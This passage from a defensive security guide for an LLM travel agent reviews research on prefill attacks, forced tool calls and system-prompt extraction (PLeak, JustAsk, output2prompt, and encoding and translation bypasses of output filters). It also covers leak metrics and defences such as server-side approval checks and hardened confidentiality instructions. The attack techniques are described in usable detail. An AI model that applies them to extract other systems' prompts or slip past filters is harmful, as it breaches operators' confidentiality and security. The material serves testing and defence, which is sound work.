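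The tests of INSEP used two kinds of opening, titles and sentences of agreement with a colon and line break. They didn't include imitated system messages or made-up references, which worked best for Struppek and colleagues, so it's unclear how well INSEP would hold up against those. A fair test of any such training should use several kinds of opening, including some that imitate the model's own style.

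The bigger limitation is that an operator who can force an opening can usually fine-tune the model too. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. Training against forced openings can't make released weights safe against someone willing to change them, but it does make misuse less convenient for people who would only try prefill, and it protects a company whose server lets a forced opening through.

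### Check the request and the whole reply

Many quick checks for refusal look for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of a reply. With a forced opening, such a check can miss a refusal that comes after an initial agreement, or count a reply as a refusal when the reasoning has already revealed everything. A filter should therefore check the complete reply, including any reasoning the user can see, before the user receives it. Long replies must then either be delayed or be checked in pieces, in which case some text may reach the user before the filter stops the rest.

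A prefill can't affect a filter that reads only the request, as Kwon points out. In Kwon's test, a probe on the prompt caught every harmful request with no false alarms when the requests were worded like its training data. On unsafe requests with different wording, its average score dropped from 0.97 to 0.49. The probe also can't be expected to work as well when the attack changes the prompt itself. For an agent, the user's request is often harmless and the attack is in a web page, so a check on the input has to cover tool output too.

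Companies that can read a model's activations could also check a reply for harm at intervals, however it began, by inserting the assistant's role marker and reading the activations there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's recognition of harm was much easier to detect from these activations than from those of the reply's ordinary tokens. The signal became clearer deeper into a harmful reply.

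Dotsinski and Eustratiadis argue that ordinary filters offer limited protection against prefill, so defences have to be inside the model. This is clearly right for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. On a hosted service, the attacker can't remove the filter, so checking the request and the complete reply still seems worthwhile alongside training.

### When the reply is a tool call

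A tool call is also text, with the tool's name first and then its arguments. If an attacker writes the start of a booking call, the model only has to fill in the remaining arguments, and a field such as the price has no natural place for a refusal or a question.

Refusal training is also unlikely to help, because booking a hotel isn't harmful in itself and is wrong here only because the user didn't approve it. The experiments above measured written answers to harmful requests, so their success rates don't measure how often a forced tool call would succeed. A prudent defender would assume that it nearly always does.

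Some interfaces offer developers a mild version of this attack as a feature, a setting that forces the model to call some tool or one particular tool. Anthropic removed this setting for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so developers can only leave the choice to the model or turn tool calls off. To get arguments that match a schema, Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends leaving the choice to the model and turning on strict tool use. Where a provider still allows forced calls, they are fine for tasks like extracting dates from a page. The travel company shouldn't force the booking tool, because the model then can't ask the user first. Strict tool use is no substitute for asking, since a booking at the attacker's hotel can have a valid hotel number, date and price.

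Tool calls do give the defender one advantage, because nothing happens until the software runs them. The company's server can wait for the complete call and compare it with a record of what the user approved in the booking interface. If the hotel, dates or price differ, the server doesn't run the call. This check works no matter who wrote the start of the reply, provided the model can't write to the approval record.

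The server should also discard unfinished calls. If a connection breaks halfway through a reply, some software sends the fragment back for the model to complete, which makes the fragment a prefill. It's safer to rerun the step from the last complete message.

The company can test this on a copy of the agent that makes no real bookings. It can insert the beginning of a booking call into conversations with and without the user's approval, then count how many calls the model completes and how many the server runs. Even if the model completes every call, the server should run only those that match an approval.

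## Test how much of the system prompt can be extracted

The travel assistant's system prompt lists the commission that each partner hotel pays. Blocking forced openings and forged turns makes this list harder to steal, but a user can still ask for it, and the assistant may well reveal it. To find out how much the assistant reveals, the company has to ask in several quite different ways. It also has to check whether the text it gets back is real, because a model sometimes makes up instructions when asked for its own.

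### How attackers get the text

The simplest attack is to ask for the instructions by name. A less obvious one is to ask the model to repeat the conversation so far, which includes the system prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five queries of these kinds and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tried the queries on 11 models, using prompts from three public collections, and kept the most credible answer for each prompt. Depending on the model, they recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in 68% to 95% of cases. The rate for GPT-4 was 86%, and each prompt cost less than a dollar to extract.

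That's a big increase from the 23.6% that Perez and Ribeiro achieved on GPT-3, probably because later models follow instructions better. Several of the 11 models receive the system prompt in a separate role, which didn't prevent the leaks. But nobody had told these models to keep their prompts secret.

An attacker can also change the form of the answer, for instance by asking for it in another language or with a symbol between the words. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito got Bing Chat's prompt by asking in Japanese, although the prompt included a rule against discussing its instructions. The same query in English failed, probably because Microsoft filtered out replies that quoted the prompt.

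Gradual questioning spreads the attack over several turns. An attacker might first ask for the assistant's name, then what it can't do, and then what its rules are. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker, JustAsk, that uses such sequences. One successful run against GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, let a computer search for the query. The attacker takes an open-weight model and a few practice system prompts, and looks for one short query q that makes the model repeat any of them. The search tries to minimise

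L(q) = −Σₚ (1/nₚ) log P(p | p + q),

where the sum runs over the practice prompts p, nₚ is the number of tokens in p, and P(p | p + q) is the probability that the model replies with p when it receives p followed by q. Repeating a whole prompt is a hard goal to start from, so the search first aims for the opening tokens and then extends the goal step by step. This works for the same reason as a forced opening.

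The finished query has 8 to 16 tokens and needn't look like a request. For models with seven billion parameters, finding it took about two hours on one high-end graphics processor. Hui and colleagues then sent four queries developed on Llama-2 to 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. The queries also made the models add a prefix to every sentence, in case a filter was looking for the original text. The researchers compared the replies and kept the longest passage that two of them shared, which recovered the exact prompt of 68% of the applications. The best single query recovered 42% of the prompts, and handwritten queries from earlier studies recovered at most 20%. The prompts averaged only 97 tokens, and the researchers chose applications with public prompts so that they could check the results.

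It's even possible to recover a prompt without asking for it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, put four ordinary questions to an application: what it is, what people can ask it, when they might use it, and how it compares with ChatGPT. Each question asks for 16 short answers. A separate small model, output2prompt, has learned from pairs of prompts and outputs to estimate the most likely prompt x from all the answers y, using

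P(x | y₁, …, y₆₄).

In a test on short user prompts answered by Llama-2 Chat, output2prompt's reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but only 21.1% matched the original word for word. An attacker may not need to contact the application if other users have published enough of its answers. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs only five outputs and no training.

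### Why one rule isn't enough

These attacks have little in common except their goal, so a rule that stops one of them often has no effect on the next.

| Rule | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests that mention the instructions | Direct requests | Requests to repeat the conversation; optimised queries; most gradual questions |
| Block replies that share five consecutive words with the prompt | Verbatim copies | Translations, paraphrases, copies with symbols between the words |
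| Check each message separately for signs of extraction | Openly suspicious messages | Gradual questions that look harmless one at a time |
| Reject text that doesn't read like normal language | Many optimised queries | Every attack in normal language |

Ordinary questions about the product get past all four rules, and the company can't refuse to answer them.

When Hui and colleagues adapted their search to avoid a blocked keyword, it still recovered the exact prompt in 65.7% of cases on one dataset. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito found that the five-word rule reduced the success of their original attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to zero. When they asked the model to put a symbol between the words or use a simple cipher, they still recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, but almost none from the much weaker Alpaca-7B, which couldn't follow the instruction. So a filter may stop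 working when the company upgrades to a more capable model.

### Leak rates in real applications

Most of these experiments used prompts that the researchers had supplied or already knew. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications whose prompts they didn't know, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent builders of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected attack queries from open security communities and sent each one to each application ten times.

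In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates between 81.0% and 93.5% depending on the platform. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included an instruction against revealing the prompt. The study doesn't report which platform had which rate.

The true prompts were secret, so the researchers needed a rule for what counted as a leak. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if the same query produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers then independently agreed that it was the prompt.

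This rule can miss real leaks. A query that extracts the prompt 30% of the time would succeed in seven or more of ten attempts only about 1% of the time, so the application would nearly always be classed as safe from that query. Yet an attacker who tried it ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing the prompt at least once. The rule can also count an invented prompt as real if the model repeats it consistently and it convinces both reviewers. It's hard to say which error is larger, but the leak rates are so high that most of the applications would still count as leaking even if a sizeable number of the leaks were false.

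### An attacker that chooses its own strategy

JustAsk, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, automates the attacker's side. It has 28 strategies, written by the researchers, of which 14 take a single message and 14 take several turns. They include role-play, claims of authority, changes of format and requests for the model to reflect on its own guidelines. JustAsk can't invent new strategies, but it learns which ones to try on a particular target. For each strategy s it calculates

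UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ is how often JustAsk has tried it, N is the number of attempts with all strategies, and c is √2. It then tries the strategy with the highest value. For example, after ten attempts, a strategy that has worked in four of eight gets 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26. Another that has failed twice gets 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so JustAsk tries the second one again, because two failures are weak evidence that it doesn't work.

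The researchers first tried the idea on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code's main agent hands some tasks to subagents, which have their own system prompts. When asked, the main agent disclosed its prompt immediately. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens, including 1,707 for the main agent. A company with several agents should therefore test what its agents reveal to each other as well as to users.

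Zheng and colleagues then ran JustAsk on 41 models and report success on every one. A single message asking the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight needed several turns. The 12 models with closed weights took 4.8 turns on average, and the six community fine-tunes took 1.3.

Choosing a strategy carefully therefore mattered for only a minority of targets. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, JustAsk reached a similarity of 0.867 to the true prompt within five attempts, while choosing strategies at random took ten. But a plain request with no strategy scored 0.80.

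Another test ran JustAsk and earlier attacks on a known prompt of 1,168 tokens to compare them. Raccoon is a collection of handwritten attack templates. The figures show the best similarity to the true prompt in three attempts, where 1 is the maximum.

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
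| output2prompt | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Raccoon did much better than JustAsk on two models and about equally well on a third. A company that tested only with JustAsk, the newest attack, could therefore underestimate how much of its system prompt can be extracted. On five deployed products, JustAsk's average similarity was 0.703, against 0.606 for Raccoon. Adding Raccoon's templates to JustAsk's strategies raised the average to 0.724.

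### Can a model invent the same prompt twice?

For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with, so they relied on a consistency score. This score is the average of the similarity between two answers to the same strategy and the similarity between answers to different strategies. They measured each similarity by converting the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculating how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a success.

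The 100% success rate depends heavily on that threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, 73.2% of the models would count as successes, and at 0.85, only 46.3% would.

There is some good evidence that consistent answers can be true. The text JustAsk got for one Claude Code subagent had a similarity of 0.94 with the prompt developers had published after decompiling the package. For Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI has released, the similarity was 0.89. In controlled conversations with known prompts, consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also used a model to judge each extracted text by comparing it with others from the same target. When this model was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most targets.

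But these checks all used targets that had a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' APIs. A developer who calls an API usually writes the system prompt, so it isn't clear that every one of these models had a hidden one to reveal. A model without one can still describe itself as helpful and honest and say that it refuses harmful requests, and it will do so consistently, because it learned this in training.

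JustAsk recovered only a basic identity and general guidelines in 68% of cases. In another 29%, it recovered a detailed structure with specific rules, and it extracted the actual text from only one model, Grok. As an example of a success, the paper describes two answers that name the model's maker, call the model helpful and safe, and mention refusing harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, well above the threshold, but almost any chat model could have written both.

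Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the clearest example, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of these never named the right one, however the researchers asked. The researchers attribute this to training data that included output from other companies' models.

Repeated answers from one model aren't like statements from independent witnesses, because they come from the same weights and can contain the same mistake. How much a repeated answer proves depends on how likely the model would be to repeat it if it were invented:

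odds after = odds before × P(repeated | real) / P(repeated | invented).

Suppose a model would repeat a general promise to be helpful 95% of the time if the promise were in its prompt and 90% of the time if it weren't (these numbers are made up). Seeing the promise twice multiplies the odds that it is in the prompt by only 1.06. Now suppose the travel assistant twice names the same little-known hotel with a commission of 11.7%. If it would do this 80% of the time with a real entry in its prompt and 0.1% of the time without one, the odds that the entry is real rise by a factor of 800. The same reasoning makes the findings of Yang, Zeng and colleagues more convincing, because some of the leaked prompts contained API keys and other details that a model would be very unlikely to invent the same way each time.

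Even when extracted text is specific and consistent, its accuracy can be in doubt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and got the same text each time. It closely matched a version that an Anthropic employee had published about a week earlier, but lacked three of its sentences and had an extra one. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, which is plausible, but the model could also have made the same error each time.

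A company testing its own agent can avoid most of this because it has the true prompt. It needs the argument when it audits someone else's product or when an outsider claims to have found its prompt. The 41 models may not matter much for planning either way. The lay summary of *Just Ask* on ICML's website recommends that developers treat system prompts as visible to determined users, and the 1,200 applications alone are reason enough to do so.

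### How much of the prompt came out

A leak can be anything from one rule to the whole text, so researchers use several measures. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito define an exact match as an extraction that contains every sentence of the prompt unchanged. Because a leak that differs by even a comma or a capital letter fails this test, they also count an extraction as successful if it contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, even with other words in between.

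ROUGE-L uses the same idea but gives a score. If the prompt has m tokens, the extracted text has n, and the longest sequence they share in the same order has L, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this can go wrong in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. The real instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. Text A says the agent must refuse to do each of these things. Text B, which is placed between tags, gives the real instruction in different words, telling the agent to retrieve future appointments and give a short overview.

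The real instruction has 22 tokens, counting "user's" as two. Text A has 28 and contains every token of the original except "should", so L is 21 and the score is 42/50, or 84.00%. Text B has 22 tokens but shares only six with the original in the same order, even if "schedule" and "scheduled" count as the same word, so its score is 12/44, or 27.27%. Text A therefore scores about three times as high as Text B, although Text A has the opposite meaning and Text B has nearly the right one. Text A would also pass the 90% test, since it contains 21 of the 22 tokens.

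Li and colleagues recommend two other measures. Sentence similarity compares embeddings of the prompt and the extracted text. Structural keyword matching measures the share of the prompt's important terms, such as tool names and constraints, that also appear in the extracted text. Both should work better for Text B, but they don't report either score for this example. Text A also mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary, so keyword matching could easily give it a high score too.

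They applied all these measures to a chatbot built on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts of varying complexity. Their own attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a typical outline of a system prompt and asks follow-up questions to fill in one part at a time. They also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with a later attack by adding it to an injection that tries to make the chatbot print a chosen sentence. Without an extracted prompt, the injection succeeded 13.3% of the time.

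| Attack | ROUGE-L | Sentence similarity | Keywords found | Later injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request or repetition | 18.3% | 49.8% | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| Request to continue from a typical first phrase | 19.8% | 60.9% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| output2prompt | 2.9% | 41.0% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| ExtraHerO | 16.5% | 75.1% | 30.9% | 76.7% |

ExtraHerO scores worse on ROUGE-L than simply asking, but it's the best of the four on the other measures. Scores also vary widely between prompts. The standard deviation of ExtraHerO's keyword score is about as large as its average.

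Keyword matching also does not penalize invented instructions, because it measures only how much of the real prompt the attacker found. In one of their examples, an inventory bot for a warehouse, ExtraHerO recovered the bot's three tools and its rule for reordering stock, and got a perfect keyword score. But the extracted prompt also included instructions to consider supplier reliability, seasonal demand and legal compliance, none of which appear in the real one. In the same example, a direct request got a reply that only asked for a product number, and this still scored 30% for sentence similarity.

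The last column of the table probably overstates how much the extracted prompts helped. The injection with an extracted prompt also words its demand differently from the one without. Output2prompt found almost none of the keywords, yet adding its guess still tripled the injection's success rate. The new wording or the extra text could explain much of that increase. A control with the same wording and an unrelated system prompt would have separated these effects.

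### Longer prompts and hidden output

Agents often have much longer system prompts than chatbots, with tool descriptions and detailed procedures. Li and colleagues sorted their 150 prompts into five levels, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. The success of a basic attack fell gradually with each level, on every measure. This drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the fourth level adds defences such as fake prompts, and the fifth consists of real prompts, some of which also have defences. Hui and colleagues isolated the effect of length better by adding more worked examples to prompts from one dataset, and also found that exact extraction became less frequent as the prompts got longer.

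A longer system prompt is harder to extract in full because the model has more chances to skip or change something, and a reply may be too short to hold all of it. Length does less to protect any particular fact in the prompt, since an attacker who wants the travel company's commissions can ask about one hotel at a time.

Agents also hide much of what their models write. Li and colleagues describe this as

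y = f(M(x | θ)),

where x is the attacker's input, θ is the system prompt, M is the model and y is what the attacker gets to see. In a simple chatbot, f passes on the whole output. In an agent, f may remove the reasoning and the tool calls and leave only a final answer or a click on a button. When the researchers made GPT-4o write its reasoning, tool calls and answer in separate parts and returned only the answer, extraction became less successful, especially by sentence similarity.

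They then tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or PCs. The attack was visible text on a web page, and an agent could leak its prompt by typing into the page.

| Agent | Direct request: sentence similarity | Direct request: keywords | ExtraHerO: sentence similarity | ExtraHerO: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 59.4% | 0% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| AppAgent | 52.6% | 0% | 82.5% | 33.3% |
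| BrowserUse | 54.2% | 0% | 86.2% | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | 55.7% | 0% | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| Agent-S | 62.9% | 0% | 86.8% | 34.6% |
| UFO | 56.2% | 0% | 79.3% | 17.1% |

Direct requests recovered no keywords from any of these agents but still scored between 53% and 63% for sentence similarity, so a score in that range isn't evidence of a leak. ExtraHerO recovered some keywords from every agent, though very few from SeeAct, whose prompt includes exceptionally wordy tool descriptions.

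Hidden output slowed these attacks, but an attacker can receive the prompt through any place where an agent can write text, such as the special requests field on a booking form. Users who chat with the travel assistant don't need such a field, because they can read its replies. Claude Code's agents disclosed their prompts in plain text, although those prompts were also long.

### Run the test on your own system

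The company can test for leaks more accurately than an outside attacker can, because it can plant facts in the prompt and look for them in the output. For the travel assistant, the test could go like this:

1. Make a copy of the production agent with the same model, filters and tools, but without real secrets or the ability to make real bookings. Put about twenty invented facts into different parts of its system prompt, such as a hotel that doesn't exist and the commission it pays. Facts survive translation and paraphrase. Add a few random strings as well, which show whether the model copies text exactly.
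2. Make a second copy with the invented facts removed. Run every attack on both copies. Any score that the second copy reaches is the baseline, because it can't have leaked the facts.
3. Try every kind of attack described above: direct requests, repetition, changes of language and format, gradual questioning, optimised queries, and ordinary questions about the product. Use a published collection of attack templates as well as an automated attacker. Repeat each query at least ten times in new conversations, because a leak that occurs once in ten attempts is still a leak.
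4. Do the same from a web page that the agent reads. If the agent has subagents, let them question each other.
5. Save everything that leaves the system, including visible reasoning, form entries, web addresses the agent opens and error messages. Before searching it for the facts, translate it back and undo any encoding.
6. Count a fact as leaked only if its meaning is right. A person should read a sample of the results, since an automatic score may not notice that a rule has turned into its opposite.

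Two numbers summarise the results. The leak rate is the share of attempts that reveal at least one fact. Coverage is the share of facts that come out in any attempt:

coverage = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ| / |F|,

where F is the set of planted facts and Fᵢ is the set that attempt i reveals. For example, if each of ten attempts reveals a different two of the twenty facts, no single reply contains more than 10% of them, but coverage is 100%. A test that scored each reply separately and required a 90% match would report no leaks at all.

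The company should report both numbers for each kind of attack, because a single average would hide one successful translation request among a hundred failed direct requests. Recording which facts leaked is also useful, since leaking a commission matters much more than leaking the tone of the greeting.

The company can test whether someone could clone the product by giving the extracted prompt to another copy of the model, sending the original and the clone the same fifty ordinary requests, and comparing what they do. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their six agents. Most of the attacks they tested produced copies whose internal text resembled the original's but which mostly chose different actions, so a comparison of agents should include which tools they call and with what arguments.

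The company can also test whether the leak helps an attacker by comparing three versions of an injection, one with the extracted prompt, one with an unrelated prompt of the same length, and one with neither. The demand should be worded the same way in all three. If the extracted prompt works no better than the unrelated one, the leak doesn't help this injection. If it works clearly better, the company should find out which sentences make the difference, perhaps those that name the booking tool or give the exact conditions under which the assistant skips its question to the user.

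## Decide what the system prompt may contain and protect the rest

If users can extract the travel assistant's commission list, the company can hide the system prompt better or remove the list from it. Removing the list is usually easier and more reliable. Some of the remaining text may still be worth protecting, but every protection has drawbacks, and a company that rents its model through an API can't use the strongest protections.

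### Whether to treat the prompt as a secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the non-profit foundation's ranking of the main security risks for applications built on language models, says that a system prompt isn't a secret and that developers shouldn't use it as a security control. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the limit might try to get around it, but this is only a risk if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. If the bank's server rejected transactions over the limit, the bank could safely publish it. OWASP also expects that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the product, so developers can't keep a prompt fully secret.

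OWASP (2026) checked experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of the ranking. It also renamed the entry "hidden context exposure", which, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, now covers any context that isn't meant for users but that an attacker can read back. For an agent, this presumably includes tool descriptions, retrieved documents and notes from earlier conversations. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists the entry eighth, down from seventh in 2025, while excessive agency (giving an agent more power than it needs) rose from sixth to third.

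Yang and colleagues, who tested the 1,200 applications, treat system prompts as valuable intellectual property. Every leaked prompt in their study revealed enough of the application's task and rules to help someone clone it. They also describe leaks that enabled further attacks. In the coding agent Windsurf, for example, the prompt revealed information about a poorly protected web-reading tool that attackers could use to steal configuration files.

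The Windsurf case fits OWASP's view too, since better checks on the tool would have stopped the theft whatever the attacker knew. Cloning is harder to dismiss, because no check on the server prevents a competitor from copying good instructions. But it's unclear how much the competitor gains. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the prompts leaked but acknowledge that they didn't measure how useful the leaked text was.

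Two of the six platforms in their study, Alibaba and Baidu, classified leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four acknowledged the reports but gave no rating.

Some developers have published their prompts. xAI put Grok's on GitHub, and Zheng and colleagues found that Grok also described its instructions in detail without resistance, which they consider a design choice. An Anthropic employee published Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt. Publishing gives up any advantage of secrecy, but it lets customers see what the developer told the model and forces the developer to remove anything harmful first.

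A company that doesn't want to publish its system prompt can still review it as if it were going to be published. Nobody would mind if the travel assistant's instructions on tone appeared on the company's website, but the company might have to explain the commission list to its customers and partner hotels.

### Move out what the model doesn't need to read

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by type. The table adds where each type belongs.

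| Content | Share of leaked prompts | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The application's task and rules | 100% | In the prompt, but the server should enforce any rule that must always hold |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | In the prompt if the model needs them; each tool should check every call |
| Knowledge base content, including private documents | 4.7% | Behind a search tool that returns only what the current user may read |
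| Developers' names, phone numbers, email and home addresses | 2.9% | Nowhere in the application |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private endpoints | 1.6% | In the server's credential storage |
| Internal rules against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 0.8% | In filters outside the model where possible |

The worst leaks, in about 17 of the 1,064 leaking applications (1.6%), exposed something an outsider could use directly. One of these applications was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the API key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the system prompt so that the model could call a route-planning tool. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak.

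The model doesn't need that key, because it only has to call the tool with a starting point and a destination. The server can then add the key, send the request to the map service and return the route without the key. The same design works for database passwords and private web addresses.

Moving a secret from the prompt to a tool's output doesn't protect it if the model still reads it. Suppose the travel company moves the commission list into a database and gives the assistant a tool that looks up commissions. A user can ask the assistant to call the tool and repeat the result. If the company wants commissions to influence which hotels appear first, the server should sort the hotels and give the model only the sorted list. Customers could still notice that certain hotels keep coming first, but they wouldn't see the rates.

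OWASP advises developers to enforce permissions outside the model as well, in a way they can audit, and to use separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. In the travel assistant, the agent that reads hotel reviews shouldn't be able to book anything. The rule about asking before spending can stay in the prompt because the booking server also checks for approval, which makes the rule's exact conditions useless to an attacker.

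### Tell the model not to reveal the rest

The easiest protection to add for the remaining text is an instruction not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested two such instructions on four models with known system prompts. One was a general instruction not to reveal the prompt. The other, which they call attack-aware, listed the types of attack in their taxonomy, with signs for recognising them and directions for responding. The scores show how close the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt, with a maximum of 1.

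| Model | No defence | General instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The general instruction lowered the average by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. These percentages may understate the effect, because a reply that leaks nothing still scores above zero. In the tests by Li and colleagues, direct requests that recovered no keywords from real agents still scored more than 0.5. If a reply that leaked nothing scored 0.5 here too, the general instruction would have removed about 20% of the similarity above that level, and the attack-aware one about 60%. Because that score wasn't measured, the order of the averages is more informative than the percentages.

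The result for the attack-aware instruction is probably optimistic for another reason. Zheng and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the instruction, so the instruction described the attacks it was tested against, and they used standard templates rather than attacks designed to get around it. A long list of attack types can also leak, which would show an attacker what to avoid.

Many instructions fail because they don't prevent the model from giving the same information in a different format. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested up to 46 system prompts that models had refused to reveal when asked directly. Requests for the same text in formats such as Morse code, system logs and YAML (a common format for configuration files) extracted at least part of the prompt 75% of the time on average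 across seven models. YAML was among the most effective formats.

A reasoning model hardened the prompts by rewriting each confidentiality statement as a set of explicit rules. The rules forbade revealing any part of the secret or anything that would help someone reconstruct it, and required refusing requests that would do so. They took priority over all other instructions and didn't mention any particular encoding. The hardened prompts lowered the average leak rate for YAML to 37%. The rate fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 89% to 54% on Llama-3-8B, where attacks using three kinds of scrambled text worked slightly better than before.

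Sahu and colleagues retested the rewritten prompts only against the same fixed attacks, and they used one model, gpt-oss-120b, both to rewrite the prompts and to judge the leaks. They also didn't measure whether the assistants still did their normal work well. But the rewrite takes so little effort that most companies should try it and then check the results on their own agent. The test prompts contained keys and other secrets, which companies should keep on a server instead.

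### Filter the replies

If a few specific facts have to stay in the prompt, the server can search each reply for them before the user sees it. This filter runs outside the model, so it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. It should cover the same outputs and encodings as the company's leak test.

PromptKeeper is a more general filter that looks for unusual probabilities rather than particular words. It works as follows:

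1. Collect normal replies from the application and calculate the average log-probability of each one: ℓ(y) = (1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the input and n is the number of tokens in the reply.
2. Use these averages to establish the range of normal values.
3. Calculate ℓ for every new reply and test whether it fits the normal range. A reply that recites the prompt may stand out, because a model can predict text it is copying very well.
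4. If the reply doesn't fit, generate another one that leaves out the prompt's content.

Yang and colleagues found that this works poorly for applications with open-ended tasks. The travel assistant might write a one-line confirmation, a detailed itinerary or a rhyme for a birthday card, and the probabilities of these replies vary widely, so the filter flags many normal replies as leaks and replaces them with worse ones. It also needs token probabilities, which not every API provides.

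A prompt injection detector may not catch extraction attempts before the model replies. DataSentinel, one such detector, caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries that Yang and colleagues used. A request to repeat earlier text may not change the agent's task, so a detector trained to find hijacking can classify it as harmless.

### Replace the prompt with something unreadable

Some defences remove the readable prompt. A model's layers process each token as a vector, so a developer can supply vectors that don't match any word. A soft prompt is a short sequence of such vectors, trained to have the desired effect on the model's output.

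Prompt obfuscation uses a soft prompt as a substitute for the system prompt. The steps are roughly these:

1. Give the model the original system prompt and a set of sample questions, and record how it responds.
2. Replace the system prompt with a soft prompt and ask the same questions.
3. Adjust the soft prompt's vectors to bring the responses closer to the recorded ones. The model's weights stay the same.
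4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses are close enough, then use only the soft prompt in production.

If vectors replace the system prompt's text in the input, an attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions receives, at best, the model's attempt to put those vectors into words. SysVec also uses vectors but adds them inside the model's middle layers, so nothing in the input represents the system prompt.

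Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, also replace the original prompt, p, with a proxy, q. The proxy has to do the application's job well while producing useless text when someone extracts it. If U measures performance on the task and e(q) is the text an attacker extracts, the aim is

U(q) ≈ U(p), with U(e(q)) far below U(p).

The second condition is useful because, unlike similarity scores, it measures whether the attacker can reproduce the task. Zhuang and colleagues tested 264 combinations of model and system prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 250 of them (94.70%), and the next-best defence protected 113 (42.80%).

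Replacing a prompt can hide its wording but not what the application does. If the replacement q works as well as the original p, the application should answer ordinary questions much as before, so an attack that reconstructs prompts from those answers, like output2prompt, would still have nearly as much to work with.

A replacement can also lose functions the sample questions didn't cover. For example, if none of them involves a cancelled flight, nothing in training ensures the travel assistant will still follow its rule for cancellations. Yang and colleagues consider this the main reason obfuscated prompts work less well.

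A lack of room in the vectors is a less likely reason. Yang and colleagues prove that a soft prompt of k vectors with d numbers each must satisfy

k × d ≥ log |S| / log(2R/η),

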